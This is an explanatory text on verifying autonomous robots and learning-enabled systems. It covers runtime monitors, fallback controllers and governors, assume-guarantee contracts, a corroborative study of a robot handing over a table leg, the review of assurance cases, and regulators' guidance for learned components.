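*Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) points out that a monitor often reads data that a software library has already altered. Suppose the proof assumes that distances are at least 100 millimetres, but the scanner's library converts them to centimetres. The monitor would then mistake a harmless 50 centimetres for 50 millimetres and raise an alarm. Sokolsky and colleagues therefore verify the monitor as well, to ensure that its alarms correspond to real violations of the assumption.

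An engineer may not know what the rest of the system needs to assume about a neural network's outputs. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) calculates this assumption from a model of the other components. The assumption allows every sequence of network outputs that guarantees safety and rules out all others. Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a walkway, 45 centimetres from the edge, and its controller moves it 10 centimetres to the right each time a network reports that it is left of centre. Five such reports in a row would take the robot over the edge. A monitor can block the fifth report without any analysis of the network.

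This doesn't work for missed cracks, because a monitor that could recognise them would be a better crack detector than the system it monitors. A monitor can only check whether the photographs resemble those in the test, for instance in brightness and sharpness. Suppose 1 photograph in 1,000 falls outside the operating conditions, and the monitor flags 90 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest. Only about 1 alert in 12 is genuine, and operators may start to ignore the alerts.

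An alarm also doesn't identify its cause. Leahy and colleagues want methods that distinguish a system outside its operating conditions from one whose model describes those conditions wrongly. If the robot needs 0.25 metres to stop because the floor is wet, it should leave the area. But if it needs that distance on a dry floor, the engineer's bound was wrong and leaving won't help.

Luckcuck and colleagues' monitors can't always show why a component failed, because their tool generates monitors from what each component guarantees, not from what it assumes. This avoids duplicate checks, since one component's assumption is often another's guarantee. But if something in the environment causes a component to fail, the monitor shows only that the component's guarantee failed. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest adding monitors for assumptions about the environment.

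Fisher and colleagues (2018) propose taking the limits from the documents that justified the robot's approval. The robot would compare its own condition and surroundings with these limits, and take remedial action if it was about to exceed them. They don't expect the robot to approve itself for conditions outside the limits.

### Fallback controllers and governors

A monitor is more useful if it can hand control to a simpler controller. In a common design, a complex controller runs the system in normal operation, and a simple, verified controller takes over when the monitor detects danger.

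The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the robot safe. Suppose the simple controller brakes, and the monitor checks the distance to the nearest obstacle every 0.1 seconds. At full speed, the robot may travel 0.1 metres before the next check, another 0.1 metres before the motors respond, and 0.2 metres while braking. The monitor must therefore switch whenever an obstacle is within 0.4 metres. The proof then covers stationary obstacles whatever the complicated controller does, provided that it can't exceed the speed limit or block the switch.

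Stopping isn't always safe. Farrell and colleagues describe a drone for inspecting mines whose fallback is to retrace its path and land. If the return flight needs 30 percent of the battery, a monitor that switches to it at 20 percent acts too late. A fallback can also fail for the same reason as the controller it replaces, for example if both rely on the same scanner and its lens is dirty. Farrell and colleagues also describe a nuclear-inspection design in which the safety system must be physically separate from the control system and independent of it.

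A governor is a small rational agent that sits between an opaque system and its motors or tools, and approves or rejects each proposed action. Suppose a neural network proposes the robot's movements. The governor might have to satisfy

□(A move ⇒ (B path_clear ∧ B enough_charge))

The model checker AJPF treats the network's proposals as arbitrary inputs, so it can prove this without examining the network. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) notes that AJPF runs before the mission, so it doesn't slow the robot down.

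A governor resembles a shield for reinforcement learning, but its rules refer to beliefs that people can read and question. Those beliefs can be false. A governor that can only reject actions may leave the robot standing in a doorway during an evacuation, so it needs a verified fallback action. With a language-model agent, the harder problem is describing what each proposed action would do. The governor can easily parse a command to delete a file, but it may have no information about who still needs it.

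### Why monitoring cannot replace verification

Fisher objects to the "far too popular" practice of building an autonomous system, letting it act freely, and relying on a monitor to flag anything bad. One reason to agree is that a monitor checks only the current run. A faulty robot can work for months without an alarm because the situation that triggers the fault hasn't arisen. Those months amount to a test record and have the same limits as other testing.

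A monitor may also raise the alarm when no good option remains. Suppose the robot must stay at least 5 centimetres from every waste barrel. It walks into a narrowing gap, and each step satisfies the rule until the next step in any direction would break it. An agent verified to keep a way out would not have entered the gap. Fisher and colleagues mention monitors that use a model of the system to predict violations, but those predictions depend on the model's accuracy.

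Leahy and colleagues point out that even a timely alarm leaves open how the system should respond. If the inspection robot's brakes weaken, it could slow down, avoid ramps, return to its charger or halt where it is. Halting is simplest to verify, but it could block an escape route. The engineer has to choose a response for each alarm and verify that response too.

For language-model agents, *Agents as Software* (2026) bases the monitor's response on whether the agent can still recover. If the agent has skipped a confirmation or relied on outdated data, the monitor can block its next action and make it replan. Once the agent has sent an email or destroyed data, later steps can't repair the run, so the monitor should abort, restart or alert a person. The monitor therefore has to check irreversible actions before the agent takes them.

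### Joining components with contracts

Engineers call an assumption/guarantee specification for a single component a contract. Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems*, give the example of a rover that crosses a grid to inspect targets:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Valid camera input and grid size | It reports the obstacles that exist | Testing and simulation |
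| Planner | The reported obstacles are real | Every plan avoids the obstacles | Theorem proving |
| Agent | Every plan avoids the obstacles | It chooses the shortest plan | Model checking |

Let a₁ and g₁ be the assumption and guarantee of one component, and a₂ and g₂ those of the next, which takes the first one's output as its input. If

a₁ ⇒ ◇g₁

a₂ ⇒ ◇g₂

g₁ ⇒ a₂

then

a₁ ⇒ ◇g₂

Applying this rule twice shows that if the camera input is valid, the agent will eventually choose the shortest path that avoids the obstacles. But this conclusion depends on the detection component, which may use machine learning and which the researchers would only test. Combining the contracts with exact logic doesn't strengthen a guarantee that rests on testing.

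Another weakness is that "eventually" sets no time limit. Luckcuck and colleagues' rule for components with several inputs assumes that each output persists once a component has produced it. But on a site where people walk about, a detected position may be out of date before the planner uses it. An engineer would have to add a time limit to the contract.

Their own rover had to inspect 12 waypoints and leave if it found dangerous radiation. They checked the agent with AJPF and proved by hand that the sensor software sorts radiation readings into the right categories. They reviewed the code of the component that estimates the rover's position rather than testing it in simulation, which would have shown little because the simulated sensors had no noise.

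The paper reports 47 simulated navigation runs. The rover stopped 21.4 centimetres from its goal on average, within its tolerance of 25 centimetres, and the paper concludes that the component met its contract. However, the contract covers every arrival, and the worst error was 43 centimetres. With one failure in 47 runs, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 10 percent, and it would be higher if more runs missed. The paper doesn't give that number. Its standard deviation of 4 millimetres must also be a mistake, since the best and worst runs alone imply at least 3.7 centimetres.

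The same method shows what the inspection robot's crack detector does to conclusions about a whole mission. Suppose the walking controller brings the camera to within 25 centimetres of the right place in at least 98 percent of attempts. From there, the detector finds each crack with a probability of at least 95 percent. The agent reports everything the detector finds. A crack then goes unreported with a probability of at most

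2% + 5% = 7%

This sum doesn't require the two kinds of failure to be independent. But if each figure comes from a test with 95 percent confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong may be as high as 10 percent, so the 7 percent limit holds with only 90 percent confidence.

These contracts do not imply that the robot reports every crack. If a detector finds each crack with a probability of 95 percent and its mistakes are independent, it will find all the cracks on a site with 40 of them only about 13 percent of the time. The detector's errors do not weaken a proof about the emergency stop, because no step in that proof uses the detector.

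### The table-leg handover

Contracts combine evidence about different components. Engineers can also apply several methods to the same component and see whether the results agree. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* did this with the robot that hands over a table leg once its sensors confirm the person's gaze, hand position and pressure. The target success rate for handovers was 95 percent in a factory and 60 percent in a laboratory.

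They started with a probabilistic model in the model checker PRISM, in which each sensor was right 95 percent of the time and the person did everything correctly. The calculated success rate was almost 100 percent, because the robot in the model could keep reading its sensors until all three agreed or it ran out of time.

In simulation, only 80 of 100 handovers succeeded. The robot sometimes dropped the leg, a possibility the model had left out. The researchers then had the real robot pick up and carry a leg 100 times. It dropped the leg 3 times, so the simulator had greatly exaggerated the problem.

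Ten volunteers next attempted ten handovers each, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. The robot dropped the leg twice, failed to detect the person's pull seven times and lost track of the hand position three times. The researchers adjusted the simulator to match these rates, partly by trial and error, and 439 of 500 new simulated runs (87.8 percent) succeeded. One run failed because the robot's control program crashed, which had not happened in the experiments.

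The PRISM model still gave almost 100 percent after they entered the measured sensor rates. Those rates were failures per handover, but the model applied them to each separate reading, so a second reading could correct the first. Once the researchers allowed one reading per handover and added the dropped legs and the crash, the model gave

0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 88.0%

The final agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had fitted both the simulator and the model to the experiments. The earlier disagreements were more useful because they revealed one kind of failure that had been left out, another that had been exaggerated, and a number that had been misinterpreted.

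The experiments alone are enough to conclude that the robot met the 60 percent target. They also suggest that it missed the 95 percent target, because the usual confidence interval for 88 successes in 100 attempts is about 80 to 94 percent. That interval is calculated as if the attempts were independent, but two of the ten volunteers had 7 of the 12 failures, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Most of the volunteers were also roboticists, and all had practised first.

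For other requirements, some methods could test what others couldn't. The robot was supposed to start at restricted speed, but broke this rule in 20 of 98 experiments and 63 of 500 simulations. The PRISM model couldn't be used to check the rule because it didn't represent speed. In the simulations, the robot and the person never came within 10 centimetres of each other, so only the experiments tested the speed limit for close contact.

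Fisher and colleagues ask when engineers should stop such a process and how closely the results need to agree, since they will never match exactly. It is sensible to stop when the remaining differences are too small to affect any decision. In this study, whether the true rate was 86 or 90 percent made no difference to either target.

### Reading an assurance case

An assurance case sets out the claim that a system is acceptable for a stated use, the argument for that claim, and the evidence behind each step. Engineers often draw it as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Part of a case for the inspection robot might argue that it won't walk into people:

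| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner registers people within half a metre | Tests with site staff | Visitors and crouching workers look similar to the scanner |
| The program orders a stop whenever the scanner signals an obstacle | Model checking | The code matches the model |
| The robot halts within 0.3 metres | Calculation and brake measurements | The floor is dry |

A reviewer should first look for unstated assumptions. The one here is that people stand still. Even if everything in the table is true, the robot can hit somebody who is walking towards it. The robot takes about half a second to stop, and a person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 0.75 metres in that time. The two are only half a metre apart when the robot begins to react, so they collide.

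The reviewer should also check that all the evidence concerns the same property. One requirement in the handover study was that the robot must hand over the leg if the person is ready. This held in all 446 simulations that tested it, but in only 88 of 98 experiments. In the simulations, "ready" meant that the sensors reported the person as ready, so a sensor error could never count as a failure.

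The opposite requirement, that the robot must not release the leg to someone who isn't ready, is more important for safety. PRISM calculated a 100 percent probability that the robot meets it, but the final model assumed that the sensors never wrongly report a person as ready. The researchers had seen no such errors, but they couldn't have, because every volunteer was ready in every attempt. A reviewer who saw only the 100 percent figure would believe that the study had settled this requirement.

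A property can also change when someone translates it into a formula. Luckcuck and colleagues wanted to prove that their rover's agent inspects each waypoint it reaches. Their first formula required only that the agent eventually perform an inspection, so an agent that skipped waypoint 4 but inspected waypoint 5 would have satisfied it. They noticed this and also checked a formula about each waypoint. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* suggests translating formulas into ordinary language, so that people without formal training can compare them with the requirements.

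Counting the same test twice makes a case look stronger than it is. The handover study summarises its three results as an average of 87.9 percent, plus or minus 0.1. That margin measures how closely three related figures agree, not the uncertainty in the success rate. Pooling the 100 experiments with the 500 simulations would narrow the interval to about 85 to 90 percent, even though the simulations' main failure rates came from the experiments.

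Cardoso and colleagues argue that confidence is higher when engineers apply several methods to each component, and they illustrate this with a table showing which of three methods suit each one. Extra methods help when they can fail for different reasons, but a proof and a simulation that use the same wrong braking distance add little to each other. Farrell and colleagues say it is still an open question how to combine such results into one defensible argument, and whether anyone can put a number on the overall confidence.

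An assurance case also needs updating. Leahy and colleagues point to "dynamic assurance cases", which include information that may change after release. If a monitor detects a wet floor, such a case could mark the claim about stopping distance, and every claim that relies on it, as unsupported.

### What regulators accept for learned components

A regulator's approval is a legal judgement as well as a technical one. In their 2018 paper, Fisher and colleagues write that certification means a system legally counts as safe enough and the risk of using it is acceptable, but it doesn't guarantee safety. They found that standards at the time mostly didn't cover autonomy. Guidance for learned components has appeared since then, but the requirements and their timing differ between aviation, road transport and medicine.

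Aviation guidance is the most cautious about change, since the FAA still treats components that keep learning in operation as a research topic. EASA's 2024 concept paper calls for "learning assurance", which means evidence about the data, the training process and the model's performance on new inputs.

Standards for road vehicles emphasize the developer's argument that the system is safe. ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for AI in road vehicles published in December 2024, calls for an assurance argument for AI components. The American standard UL 4600 takes a similar approach to whole autonomous vehicles and sets no pass mark for performance. Under American federal law, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no federal agency approves driving software before its release. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles instead require an authority to assess the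 manufacturer's safety evidence before approval.

Medical guidance relies more openly on statistics. In draft guidance published in January 2025, the FDA asks manufacturers to test AI devices on data independent of the training data and to report results for relevant groups of patients. It had finalised its guidance on change control plans for AI devices in December 2024.

None of these documents requires a proof that a network gives the right answer on every input. They differ more in their rules for new versions. Suppose a company retrains an image-recognition network every year. On an aircraft, each version would need new safety assurance. In a medical device, the company could release each version without a new submission if an authorised plan covered the change. In an American car, the company could release each version without federal approval, but would still have to recall the vehicles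 if the version proved unsafe.
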